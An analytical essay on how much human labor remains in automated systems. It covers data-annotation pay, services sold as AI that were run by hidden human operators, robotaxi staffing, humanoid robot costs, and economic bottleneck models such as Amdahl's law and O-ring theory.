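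The hourly rate of $1.22 was slightly above the Egyptian average of $1.01, so low rates were only part of the problem. Someone working 40 hours a week at that rate would earn about $211 a month, more than the average Egyptian salary of $195. But platforms don't offer steady work, and almost half of the respondents had earned less than $30 in the previous month. The $1.22 figure may also be too high. Elsewhere, Raymond and colleagues put average earnings over three months at $54 for men and $49 for women. If those are totals rather than monthly averages, respondents earned closer to 35 cents an hour.

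Raymond and colleagues compare the Egyptian rate with the ILO's 2018 average of $4.43 an hour. The ILO's figure appears to include workers in rich countries, so the gap doesn't show that pay in Egypt has fallen. The survey also missed workers at outsourcing companies, who may have regular hours and a salary.

Getting paid can also be difficult. One respondent reported waiting 39 days for Clickworker to release money to PayPal, then until the start of the next month for it to reach a bank card. One hundred and twenty respondents had used unofficial go-betweens in the United Arab Emirates to receive their earnings.

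For *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) spent eight months interviewing 34 online workers in Bangladesh and observing about 60 hours of classes at training centers. Clients and platforms made workers sign non-disclosure agreements, barred them from showing finished work in their portfolios and sometimes threatened legal action if they claimed credit for it. These restrictions hide the work from future clients as well as the public. A labeler with years of experience may be unable to prove it and so have to compete on price with beginners.

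One worker, Abdullah, rents a desk at a training center because he owns no computer. He supplements his online income by working at a fuel station for about $90 a month. Only 15 of the 34 workers had done data annotation. The others were designers, web developers and writers, so the study is better evidence about online freelancing in Bangladesh than about data work.

Data workers have little legal protection. GIZ describes short-term contracts, sometimes with no written terms, and chains of subcontractors that keep workers outside national labor law. Egypt's 2025 labor law doesn't mention platform work. According to SOMO, a Dutch organization that researches multinational companies, one platform that Google used made workers give up the right to collective legal action. SOMO also says that some workers in the Philippines who labeled data for Google's self-driving car division reported pay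 below the legal minimum.

Well-paid specialists have insecure contracts too. Katya, a content marketer who lost work to AI, joined a project at Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and then canceled it. Like most of the workers Dzieza interviewed, she never learned which laboratory the data was for. Monitoring software recorded workers' time to the second, and some workers switched it off and continued unpaid because they feared being fired for slowness. As a result, the company's records understate the labor. If a task has a time limit of three and a half hours and a worker secretly spends eight, more than half of the work goes unrecorded.

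### Fewer labelers, costlier experts

AI models can now do some of the routine rating and labeling. Developers can give a model written principles and have it choose the better of two answers, as in a method Anthropic published in 2022. A model can also label data first, and people then check only the labels it has low confidence in.

A hypothetical project shows how much labor the second method can save. If a person takes 30 seconds to label an image, labeling a million images takes about 8,300 hours. When a model labels them all and people recheck the least certain 10% and spot-check 2% of the rest, the work falls to about 980 hours, or 12% of the original. The saving depends on the model being less certain about the labels it gets wrong. If it mislabels a rare kind of road sign with high confidence, people would see only about one in fifty of those mistakes.

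There is little direct evidence of how far automation has replaced human annotators. Oxford Economics reports that humans still have the dominant share of the annotation market, but it gives no percentage. It argues that machines cannot take over, partly on the grounds that the best model scored about 37% on a difficult test. That score is a weak basis for predictions because models' scores on such tests have risen quickly. Scale AI also earns its money from human annotation. GIZ, which has no such financial interest, likewise says that artificial data still needs people to check and refine it. One of the 34 participants in Rahman and Sultana's study in Bangladesh said there was less work because clients had switched to automated tools.

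Job cuts are easier to identify than their causes. According to Business Insider, Mercor told thousands of contractors in November 2025 that a large project for Meta was ending because its scope had changed, and soon offered them similar work for lower pay. A similar project would have been unnecessary if Meta's models had learned to do the task, so the cut looks more like a way to reduce pay than like automation.

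Spending on experts has grown. Mercor started in 2023 as a hiring platform for software engineers, and within about two years investors valued it at $10 billion. The company says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Moneywise's *'Workers are treated like cattle'* cites a Bloomberg report that Mercor pays contractors more than $2 million a day. That is about $730 million a year, or 5% to 9% of Oxford Economics' estimate of global spending on data annotation in 2024. It averages roughly $470 a week for each of the 30,000, so even at Mercor most people probably work part-time.

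The highest rates far exceed any in the Egyptian survey. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks job boards, reported that platforms' median advertised pay for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents ranged from $24 to $300 an hour on December 4, 2026. Advertised rates are a poor guide to income, because a project may last only a few days, and pay often falls while it runs. Katya's third project paid $8 an hour less than her first, for harder tasks in the same time. Almost everyone Dzieza interviewed described similar changes.

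These trends can move headcount, hours and cost in different directions. Suppose a laboratory replaces 1,000 raters, who each work 20 hours a week at $5 an hour, with 100 specialists who each work 10 hours a week at $100 an hour. Headcount falls by 90% and hours fall by 95%, but the weekly bill stays at $100,000. The laboratory would seem to hardly need people anymore if its dependence were measured in hours, but to need them as much as before if it were measured in spending.

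Both trends are real, but nobody publishes yearly counts of data workers, so it is uncertain whether the total is falling. The hours needed for any given task have probably dropped sharply, and laboratories respond by paying for harder tasks. Longreads, which published an English excerpt of Dzieza's feature, notes that the number of people doing data work may keep rising, although each gig lasts only until machines can imitate it. Rani and Dhir go further in *The Artificial Intelligence illusion*, arguing that AI relies on workers more than it replaces them. That fairly describes the companies that build AI, but the claim is weaker for the economy as a whole, because a rubric that took a lawyer a day to write could help automate the same task in thousands of law offices.

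Some of the data that laboratories buy as human-made already comes from machines. A retail specialist in Dzieza's feature saw the time limit for writing a question that would stump a chatbot fall from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She began asking chatbots how to defeat them, and used another chatbot to make the result sound human. Data companies try to stop this because models can degrade when they train on other models' output. Developers also deliberately train on machine-made data after filtering it, so the greater danger is undisclosed machine-made data, which nobody knows to check.

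### Automatic services that people ran

In some services sold as automated, people do much of the work. Three American cases differ in how much work people did and in how well outsiders have established the facts.

Amazon's Just Walk Out is a checkout-free system used in its Amazon Go shops and others. In 2024 the news site The Information reported that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, compared with an internal target of about 50, and that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system. Amazon called this account inaccurate. It said that its software produces the receipts, and that the reviewers mainly label video to improve the software and confirm only a small minority of purchases, when the software is uncertain. Amazon did not publish the exact share.

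The accounts from The Information and Amazon conflict less than they seem to, because "reviewing" a sale can mean two kinds of work. Someone who watches a video of a sale after the customer has received the bill is labeling data, and the shop could open tomorrow without them. Someone who decides what the bill should contain is doing part of a cashier's job. The Information's figure doesn't separate the two, and Amazon's answer gives no number for either, so how much the system depends on people remains unknown.

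Training a system to track what shoppers take requires people to review a lot of video. Joan Kinyua, a Kenyan who began labeling data in 2017, recalls in WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI* watching videos of supermarket shoppers and marking whether they put each item in the cart or returned it. She doesn't name the company, and the data came from Europe.

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders that it said eliminated human order taking. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that order takers Presto employed abroad, mostly in the Philippines and India, processed the vast majority of the orders placed through the system. According to Cooley PubCo's *SEC charges AI washing* (2025), the first version of Presto's own technology needed a person for every order, and a more advanced pilot version needed one for about 70% of orders between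 June and December 2023.

Meanwhile, Presto reported that about 95% of orders went through without intervention, but it counted only intervention by the restaurant's own staff, not by the workers abroad. If both rates applied to the same 100 orders, restaurant employees would have stepped in on 5 and remote workers on 70. A restaurant owner would see a system that had removed almost all of the work, even though remote workers were still typing in most of the orders. The company settled with the SEC in January 2025 without paying a fine (Perera, 2025, *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*).

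The fall from 100% to 70% suggests that Presto's technology was improving, and using people while software learns is a common and reasonable way to build a product. The SEC objected to what the company told investors. If Presto had published the 70% figure, investors could have judged how far the system was from running without human help.

The third and most extreme case is Nate, a shopping app that claimed to use AI to complete purchases on any retailer's website. It raised $40 million on that basis, according to Combs (2025), *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged*. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors. According to the US Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the app's actual automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Prosecutors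 allege that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center completed the purchases by hand, and that Saniger restricted access to the internal display of the automation rate and told staff it was a trade secret.

These are allegations, and the court documents also describe bots that completed some transactions. That could fit with the zero rate if the bots came later or prosecutors don't count them as AI. But the charges explain why a company would hide such workers from investors in particular. Investors pay a high price for a software company because its costs grow much more slowly than its sales. If a person types in every order, twice as many orders need about twice as many people, and the company is worth about as much as a call center.

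According to Combs, Saniger came under scrutiny after a natural disaster struck the Philippines and affected the operation. Such a disruption can expose human labor that investors were not told about, because it would not have affected software running in a data center in the same way.

### If every data worker stopped

The disaster was an accidental and partial version of the removal test, a thought experiment about what would stop if one group of workers were taken away. In the table, that group is everyone who does data work in the broad sense, including moderators and people who check live output. The delays are again rough estimates.

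| System | What the workers do | What happens if they all stop |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping app with hidden order entry | Carry out the purchases | Orders stop within minutes |
| Voice ordering like Presto's 2023 pilot | Enter about 70% of orders | Restaurant staff have to take most orders at once |
| Checkout-free shop | Confirm unclear purchases and label video | Clear receipts still go out; unclear ones wait or contain mistakes |
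| Social network | Judge reported posts and appeals | Filters keep working, but unresolved reports pile up within hours |
| Spam filter | Label new kinds of spam | It gets worse over weeks as spammers adapt |
| Search engine | Rate the quality of results | It works as before, but engineers find it harder to test changes |
| Chatbot | Rate answers and write problems | The current model runs on; later ones improve more slowly in some fields |
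| License plate reader | Labeled the original images | It runs on until plates or cameras change |

The services at the top of the table fail quickly without their workers because people do all or much of the advertised task. A worker's absence has the same effect as a cashier's. Calling these people data workers hides how urgently the services need them.

How quickly a model becomes outdated depends on how fast the world changes around it. License plates keep the same design for years, but spammers change their messages to get past filters, so a spam filter becomes outdated much faster than a plate reader. The filter would still decline gradually, because users supply free labels when they click "report spam". A social network depends more on paid workers, because deciding whether a post is a threat or a joke often takes knowledge of the local language and politics.

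Laboratories buy expert data intermittently, which is evidence that they can manage without it for a while. Dzieza's interviewees described projects that stopped for weeks or months and then restarted at short notice. No chatbot went offline when Katya's project ended, but a robotaxi company that paused its remote agents' work in this way would leave cars standing in the road.

A longer stoppage would affect fields differently. Developers could keep training models to write software, because they could still use automatic tests to check whether a program works. For legal advice or teaching, they could keep using the rubrics that experts had already written. Those rubrics would become less useful as models learned to satisfy them and as laws changed, and no experts would be writing new ones.

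## How much human labor remains in total

Technicians, floor responders, remote agents and data workers all spend time on automated systems. The remaining human share is their total time divided by the hours the same output took before automation.

### Counting the hours

The unit of output should be something a customer receives, such as a delivered parcel or a completed ride. Vehicle miles are a poor unit because a robotaxi driving empty to its next passenger adds miles without serving anyone.

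The hours people worked before automation include maintenance as well as the job the machine took over. Taxis with drivers also needed mechanics, so anyone who counts robotaxi mechanics must count taxi mechanics too.

Hours worked after automation are harder to tally because several employers pay for them. *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, an article on automated-vehicle safety, provides a useful checklist of the work people do: operating equipment, supervising it, making decisions for it, responding to incidents, standing by and doing maintenance. They may do any of these on site or remotely. A remote agent's idle minutes on standby are easy to forget, but they are working time that the service needs.

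Data work happens mostly before the first unit of output, so it has to be spread out:

data-work hours per unit = hours spent on the data ÷ units produced in the model's useful life

Suppose an airline replaces its bag-drop counters with machines. An agent used to spend three minutes on each bag, or 50 hours per 1,000 bags. Now travelers spend a minute printing and attaching their own tags. The vendor's labelers spent 6,000 hours training the model that recognizes bags on camera, and the model handles 20 million bags before a new one replaces it.

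| Who counts | Hours added per 1,000 bags | Running total | Remaining human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The airline's floor attendants | 8 | 8 | 16% |
| The vendor's technicians | 1.5 | 9.5 | 19% |
| A contractor's remote agents | 1 | 10.5 | 21% |
| The vendor's data workers | 0.3 | 10.8 | 22% |
| Travelers | 16.7 | 27.5 | 55% |

The airline could truthfully report that it had cut labor by 84%, and a critic could truthfully put the cut at 45%. Most of the gap depends on whether the travelers' minute of work is counted. That minute is part of the human effort bag drop takes, but it doesn't affect how many agents the airline will hire. If the machines also shorten the line by five minutes, travelers save time overall even though they do more of the work.

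Data work adds negligible labor per bag only because the model handles so many bags. If the vendor had to replace the model after 500,000 bags, data work would add 12 hours per 1,000 bags, more than the floor attendants do.

Engineers who adapt a machine to a site also belong in the count. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, describes six parcel-sorting robots that Robot Era installed at a China Post logistics center in Shenzhen. They sorted about 600 parcels an hour in the company's tests, but only about 100 at first in the dim, crowded center. Engineers worked nights alongside them for about half a year, until the robots reached 1,200 an hour, the pace of the fastest human sorters.

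If five engineers spent those six months there full time, they put in about 5,200 hours. The six robots, each sorting 1,200 parcels an hour over a seven-hour night, would do work that takes average sorters about 50 hours. They would need more than 100 nights to save as many hours as the engineers spent, and longer if we count the time people spend freeing stuck robots. Later sites should need less tuning.

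### Taxi work without drivers

The best published research on who does the remaining work covers robotaxis. *Shifting, Not Shrinking?* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2023) lists who does each task, based on interviews with 13 experts, 11 rides in a commercial robotaxi service and detailed studies of taxi and ride-hailing drivers.

| Task | Ride-hailing | Robotaxi service |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driver | Vehicle |
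| Cleaning and refueling | Driver | Service technician |
| Helping passengers in the car | Driver | Nobody |
| Answering riders' questions | Driver and app | Remote assistant and app |
| Dealing with accidents | Driver | Field agent |
| Monitoring and advising the car | Nobody | Remote assistant |
| Matching cars to riders | App | App, with human dispatchers at some companies |
| Repairs | Mechanic | Mechanic, who also services sensors |

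A taxi driver's job included at least five tasks, and the software took over one of them. Nobody took over helping passengers, such as getting a disabled rider into the seat, and one interviewee saw very little technology that could replace that kind of help. A robotaxi ride therefore provides slightly less service than a taxi ride, and part of the apparent labor saving comes from work that is no longer done.

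A later article, *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2026), describes three patterns in how companies regroup tasks into jobs: distributing, consolidating and scaffolding. Distributing fits the driver's old tasks, which are now split among several people. Consolidating fits the remote assistant, who combines customer service with advice to the car. Scaffolding presumably refers to jobs that support the new technology, such as remote monitoring, which ordinary taxis never needed. The article argues that analysts who look only at driving miss these changes in the jobs around it.

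In *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024) estimated that replacing taxis with robotaxis would cut the number of frontline jobs by 57% to 76%. They interviewed 27 experts on robotaxi operations and regulation, observed commercial services, and modeled the costs of a taxi company and a robotaxi company from individual expenses. The remaining jobs would generally pay more. Labor would still be a significant cost, but robotaxis would be cheaper to run than taxis.

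In the model, assigning more vehicles to each worker cuts costs sharply at first, but the savings soon shrink. A worker who costs $30 an hour adds $15 to the hourly cost of each car when looking after two cars, $3 with ten and $0.75 with forty. Kaplan and colleagues advise companies to weigh the small savings from raising an already high number of cars per worker against the effects on passengers and workers.

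The estimate covers frontline jobs, and the 2023 list also left out the people who write the app and train the driving software. This omission is large for a small fleet. If 1,000 engineers and data workers spend five years on the software, or 10 million hours in all, while the fleet provides 400,000 rides a week, as Waymo's did in February 2026, development adds almost six minutes of labor to each ride. A taxi driver would need about 30 minutes to drive the ten miles that Waymo's cars cover per ride. With ten times as many rides, development would add about 35 seconds to each.

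Passenger demand for attendants could also bring some of the labor back. *AI Behind the Wheel*, Kaplan's dissertation, includes a survey of 1,694 people in the Washington, D.C., area. On average, they would pay extra for an autonomous ride only if an attendant was on board. An attendant in every car would push the remaining human share above 100%, since the depot and remote staff would still be needed. But the survey dates from October 2021, when few people had ridden in a robotaxi, and Waymo's later ridership suggests that many passengers will ride without an attendant.

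### What an hour of Digit costs

Companies rarely publish how many hours of human labor a machine needs, but they sometimes publish its price. Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoid robots, disclosed prices in a merger filing before its shares began trading in November 2026. Its robot, Digit, mostly moves plastic bins in warehouses and factories. According to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026), which cites the filing, a customer can lease the newest model for about $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance, plus $25,000 for setup.

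The lease costs $102,000 a year. Spreading the setup fee over the robot's assumed five-year life adds $5,000 a year, for a total of $107,000. The cost per hour depends on how many hours the robot works, because the annual cost stays the same.

| Hours per week | Cost per hour | Cost of one human hour's output if Digit works half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $51 | $103 |
| 68 | $30 | $61 |
| 80 | $26 | $51 |
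| 120 | $17 | $34 |

Agility compares Digit with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour including benefits. Rojas (2026) points out in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* that Digit is cheaper only if it works at least about 68 hours a week and does as much per hour as the worker. Agility hasn't published how many bins Digit moves per hour. Rojas also reports that it currently takes roughly two humanoid robots to match one person. At that pace, Digit would cost more than the worker even at 120 hours a week. To break even on that schedule, it needs at least 56% of a person's speed.

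The $30.50 worker is also fairly expensive. In *Agility Robotics*, an investor's reading of the filing, Sankar (2026) starts from the median wage of US hand laborers and material movers, $18.38 an hour in May 2025, and arrives at $24 to $28 with benefits or an agency's fee. To match that hourly cost, Digit has to run for 74 to 86 hours a week. A single-shift warehouse can't offer that many hours, whatever the robot can do.

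Agility also sells Digit outright for about $200,000, plus $20,000 for setup and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. It claims that customers recover their investment in 1.1 years, based on dividing the $200,000 price by a year of the worker's wages at 120 hours a week, about $190,000. According to Huxiu, this leaves out the setup fee and the yearly charge. With both included, customers recover their investment in about 1.4 years, still assuming that every robot hour replaces a human hour.

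The price of the first big order is close to the list price. *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* (Black, 2026) reports contracts worth $300 million for 1,000 robots over three years, or $100,000 per robot per year. Sankar adds that the buyer receives rights to Agility shares as the robots arrive, so the real price is lower.

The lease price of a Digit robot includes the labor of Agility's technicians, so a customer comparing the robot with a worker won't see those hours. Sankar puts Agility's cost of servicing one robot at about $15,000 a year. If all of it paid for technicians at $45 an hour, each Digit would take about 330 hours of their time a year, which is 5% of the robot's working hours on a 120-hour week and 16% on a 40-hour week. The technicians' true share is probably lower, because the money also covers parts and software. But neither percentage includes the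 time that people at the customer's site spend restarting the robot, bringing it bins and picking up what it drops.

Huxiu found no company that had published the price, working hours, human interventions and actual savings for the same humanoid robot project. Digit's break-even point is calculated from a price list, so it indicates how long the robot would have to work to recover its cost rather than how long it actually works.

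### Technicians in the national figures

If automation mainly turned warehouse workers into technicians, technician jobs should grow by about as many as the warehouse jobs at risk. Occupational statistics suit this test because they count mechanics the same way whether a warehouse or a vendor employs them.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts roughly half a million Americans working as industrial machinery mechanics, machinery maintenance workers or millwrights (who install and move heavy machines). It has recently projected that this workforce will grow by 13% to 15% over a decade, several times as fast as total employment. Hand laborers and material movers, a group that includes most warehouse pickers and packers, number more than six million, and the bureau expects slower growth for them.

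Even 15% growth would create only about 75,000 mechanics' jobs in ten years. A 1.25% fall in the number of hand laborers, currently six million, would cancel that out. In internal documents, Amazon alone envisaged avoiding 600,000 hires by 2033, eight times as many. Not all the new mechanics' jobs would result from warehouse robots, since most of these mechanics work in factories.

The comparison is imperfect because such projections rely on past trends, and a sudden spread of humanoid robots could raise demand for mechanics well above them. Some robot technicians are also counted under other occupations, such as electro-mechanical technicians. But the gap would remain even if the number of technicians doubled.

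### Relocated or removed

The claim that automation relocates work and the claim that it removes work are easier to judge separately for headcount, hours, pay and place.

Headcount estimates point to a net loss of jobs. In Kaplan's 2024 model, frontline jobs fall to between 24% and 43% of their former number. The 2023 paper on whether labor is shifting or shrinking put US taxi and ride-hailing jobs at more than 830,000. Applying the model's range to all of them would leave roughly 200,000 to 360,000. Amazon's planned savings at Shreveport are smaller but also suggest a net loss, even with extra technicians.

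Hours may fall by less than headcount. Many ride-hailing drivers work part-time, while depot staff tend to have full shifts. If 43 people working 40 hours a week replace 100 drivers working 20, headcount falls by 57% but hours by only 14%. If 24 people replace them, headcount falls by 76% and hours by 52%. In *End of the Road?*, Salman (2025) found that employment in truck driving fell more in areas more exposed to autonomous vehicles, and that the remaining drivers there worked longer hours. If a tenth of drivers left and the others worked 5% longer, total hours would fall by only 5.5%.

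Salman's paper covers both expected and actual displacement. Some drivers may have left, or decided against getting a license, because they feared automation. A before-and-after count at any one company would miss these people, who lose work before the machines arrive.

Defenders of automation are partly right about pay. The remaining robotaxi jobs pay more, and US mechanics earn a median of a little over $60,000 a year, about 1.6 times the pay of hand laborers. But in Kaplan's model, the remaining workers would have to earn 2.3 to 4.2 times what the drivers did to keep total wages level. If they earned 1.6 times as much, total pay would still fall by 31% to 62%. The higher pay also may not go to the people who lost their jobs. The 2023 paper notes that many drivers are immigrants or members of racial minorities who can't get full-time wage work, and questions whether they could move into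 the new roles.

The case that automation relocates human labor is strongest in the geographic sense. Cleaners, mechanics and field agents have to be near the cars, but remote assistants can work anywhere, and about half of Waymo's are in the Philippines. The consulting firm BCG expects about 350,000 robotaxis in the United States by 2035 in its base scenario. At Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per remote assistant on duty, that fleet would need about 8,100 assistants at any time, or some 34,000 employees to cover all shifts. Moving all these jobs abroad would matter to the countries that received them, but they would equal only a small part of the driving jobs lost in the United States.

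Growing demand could keep total employment up even as each ride needs less human labor. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, argues that a sector can have massive layoffs if lower prices don't lead customers to buy more. For robotaxis, the number of rides would have to grow to between 2.3 and 4.2 times its old level to keep the number of frontline jobs constant. This could happen if fares fall far enough to draw people out of their own cars, but rides taken from existing taxis don't add to the total.

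According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026), the effect on labor will differ widely between platforms that offer only robotaxis and networks that mix them with human drivers. A mixed network could keep its robotaxis busy all day and call on human drivers for the evening rush. This would keep the robotaxis' cost per ride low. Kaplan and colleagues found that utilization and annual mileage affect robotaxis' competitiveness most. Human drivers would keep some work, but mainly in short, irregular shifts.

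The evidence that automation relocates human labor rather than removing it is strongest for new or small systems. Presto's restaurant ordering system still needed a person for most orders, and a robot in its first months at a warehouse may take more engineering time than it saves in labor. In mature, large-scale systems, the evidence suggests that most of the old hours disappear and fewer, better-paid hours replace them. The exact share of labor that remains is uncertain because no operator publishes its own hours together with those of its vendors, contractors and data workers.

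## Why the remaining human work limits the speed of automation

Even a small amount of remaining human work can restrict how much an automated system produces. If 1,000 robots need five technicians, an operator can't run 100,000 robots without finding 500 technicians or making the robots more reliable. Economists call such a task a bottleneck. The argument that bottlenecks will slow automation has four steps:

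- Some human tasks are essential, so output stops without them.
- Extra machines are a poor replacement for people in these tasks.
- People improve at these tasks more slowly than machines improve at theirs.
- The human tasks therefore set the pace for the whole system.

The last step follows from the other three, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### The limit on output per hour

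Suppose a parcel used to take 100 seconds of human time and machines take over 95 of them. Five seconds remain, so the remaining human share, *s*, is 5%, and the same workers can handle 20 times as many parcels. Faster or cheaper machines can't raise that number, because each parcel still takes five seconds of someone's time. In general:

maximum gain in output per human hour = 1 ÷ *s*

In computer science, the same arithmetic is called Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processors can speed up a program. Cost savings are smaller than the formula suggests, because machines also cost money.

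Automating the last few percent of human work raises the limit on speed the most. Cutting the share of work that people still do, *s*, from 50% to 45% raises the limit from 2 to 2.2 times the original speed, while cutting it from 6% to 1% raises the limit from about 17 to 100 times, even though both changes remove the same number of hours per parcel.

The formula assumes that every parcel needs five seconds of human work however cheap machines become, but an operator can often use more machinery to save human time. If robots became cheap enough, for example, throwing away broken ones would cost less than paying technicians to repair them.

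Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, the recipe is fixed. At one or above, no single task is essential, and the limit disappears. In between, the limit becomes:

maximum gain = (1 ÷ *s*)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives this formula for AI research, where *s* is the share of research tasks that only people can do. The table shows how fast the limit rises.

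| Remaining human share | Fixed recipe (σ = 0) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times | 10 times | 25 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 72 times | 400 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |

Part of this gain comes from people changing jobs. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) give a formula for the gain when machines do 95% of tasks with infinite productivity, which comes to about 3.6 times at σ = 0.3. Tadepalli's formula gives a gain 20 times larger because in it everyone moves from the automated tasks into the remaining 5%, while Jones and Tonetti's leaves the output of the human tasks unchanged. How close an economy gets to the higher number therefore depends on how many former pickers can become technicians.

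Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for σ. They argue that σ must be lower than published estimates of how easily capital replaces labor, most of which fall between 0.3 and 0.7. They also note that the share of US business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, their share should have risen. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive.

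These averages cover a whole economy, so they are weak evidence about any particular pair of inputs, such as robots and their technicians. They also cover machines that were less able to replace people than current AI is.

### From O-rings to weak links

Four economic models extend this arithmetic in different ways. Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) adds quality. It is named after the components whose malfunction in cold weather caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode in 1986. The paper models production as a series of tasks and multiplies together the share of the product's value that survives each one. If each task preserves 99% of the value, ten tasks preserve about 90%, but 100 tasks preserve only 37%. In this model, two mediocre workers can't replace a good one, so an employer can't fix a badly done task by adding staff.

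In an automated system, flawless machines don't make up for careless repairs. Better machines also make a good technician more valuable. Raising the success rate of repairs from 80% to 90% increases output by ten percentage points if everything else works perfectly, but by only four if the rest of the system works 40% of the time.

William Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) explains why the human part of a system becomes more expensive over time. It divides the economy into activities where output per hour keeps rising, such as manufacturing, and activities where it hardly rises, such as teaching and live music. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labor in any economy. Wages rise in both sectors because workers can move between them, so the cost of the second kind of activity climbs without limit. Economists call this the cost disease. If wages rise 2%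 a year, a two-hour repair that never gets faster costs twice as much after 35 years.

If customers still want the same mix of products, workers have to move into the stagnant activities, and growth slows. In Baumol's model, the economy's growth rate equals productivity growth in the improving sector times the share of workers still employed there. If productivity in that sector grows 4% a year, the economy grows 2% a year when half the workers are employed there and 0.4% when a tenth are.

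Jones and Tonetti combine these ideas into a theory of "weak links" and test it on US data. They estimate that machines' productivity at automated tasks has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at human tasks. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their machines, the US private sector would have lost 87% of its overall productivity growth through 2023. Most of the benefit came from moving more tasks to machines, because when machines improve at a fixed set of tasks, the human tasks soon become the constraint.

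In the same model, even extreme progress on some tasks produces only small gains in output. According to Jones and Tonetti, infinite productivity in everything software does today, which accounts for about 2% of GDP, would raise US output by about 2% if σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% if σ = 0.3. Infinite productivity in all cognitive labor, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by less than a fifth if σ = 0.3.

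The evidence behind the historical estimates is weak. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by giving ChatGPT lists of tasks and having it estimate the share of each task that machines did in each period. If the true rate of automation was half that estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people in the private sector falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The conclusion that weak links exist doesn't depend on this measurement, but the estimate of their size does.

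The fourth model, from *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), describes a single job in which a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. The qualities of these tasks multiply to determine output, as in Kremer's model. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. If a technician who repairs robots spends half the day ordering parts and writing reports, software that does this paperwork doubles the time available for repairs. The technician's income can rise because the output of the whole system now depends more on those repairs.

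Gans and Goldfarb's model also implies that companies will automate tasks in bundles, because automating one task changes what a company gains from automating the next. They conclude that forecasts that simply add up the tasks at risk will overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans adds that the outcome depends on demand. If customers don't want more of the service, companies may employ fewer people in a job that is 90% automated.

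### Rare cases

Exceptions may become harder to eliminate as they become rarer. Developers tend to fix the common ones first, because each fix prevents many requests for help and there are plenty of examples to learn from. This leaves a long list of situations that rarely happen.

Most driving data contains almost nothing that helps a car avoid a crash, a problem Liu and Feng (2022) call the curse of rarity in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*. In their analysis, if one example in a million is informative, reaching the same precision takes at least a million times as many examples when training on all the data as when training on the informative ones alone. They propose using only the informative examples, but selecting these is difficult because near misses can be as useful as crashes.

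Current fleets have driven too few miles to have met the rarest situations often. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, reports that Waymo had passed 200 million autonomous miles by December 2026. A situation that arises once in a million miles would have come up about 200 times for Waymo and ten times for Tesla. One that arises once in 100 million miles, roughly the frequency of fatal crashes with human drivers, would have come up about twice for Waymo and probably never for Tesla. Waymo has used a related argument against its competitors, calling the idea of gradually developing driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit", according to Lambert (2026) in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*.

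Rare cases have delayed robotaxis but not prevented them. Liu and Feng wrote in 2022 that nobody could yet buy a vehicle that, in at least some conditions, drives itself without a human backup. Less than four years later, Waymo was providing 400,000 rides a week. A company can start selling a service long before it has solved every rare case if remote staff handle the rest.

Removing those staff takes much longer. Suppose a company wants to cut its rate of requests for human help from one every five miles, about what Cruise reported in 2023, to one every 5,000 miles. It has to halve the rate about ten times, because ten halvings reduce it by a factor of 1,024. How long this takes depends on how long the first halving takes and whether later ones take longer.

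| First halving takes | All ten take equally long | Each takes 20% longer than the last | Each takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 6.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 13 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 26 years | 6.5 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 52 years | 13 years |

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's AI work, described something like the equal pace in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called progress a "march of nines", in which each step takes about the same amount of work, such as going from 99% to 99.9% reliability. The curse of rarity suggests that progress is closer to the slower column. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) offers some support for this, reporting that the reliability of AI agents improved more slowly than their accuracy.

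Public data on real systems is scarce. If Motional's remote sessions did fall by 89% between 2022 and early 2026, they halved about three times in roughly four years. At that pace, ten halvings would take about 12 years.

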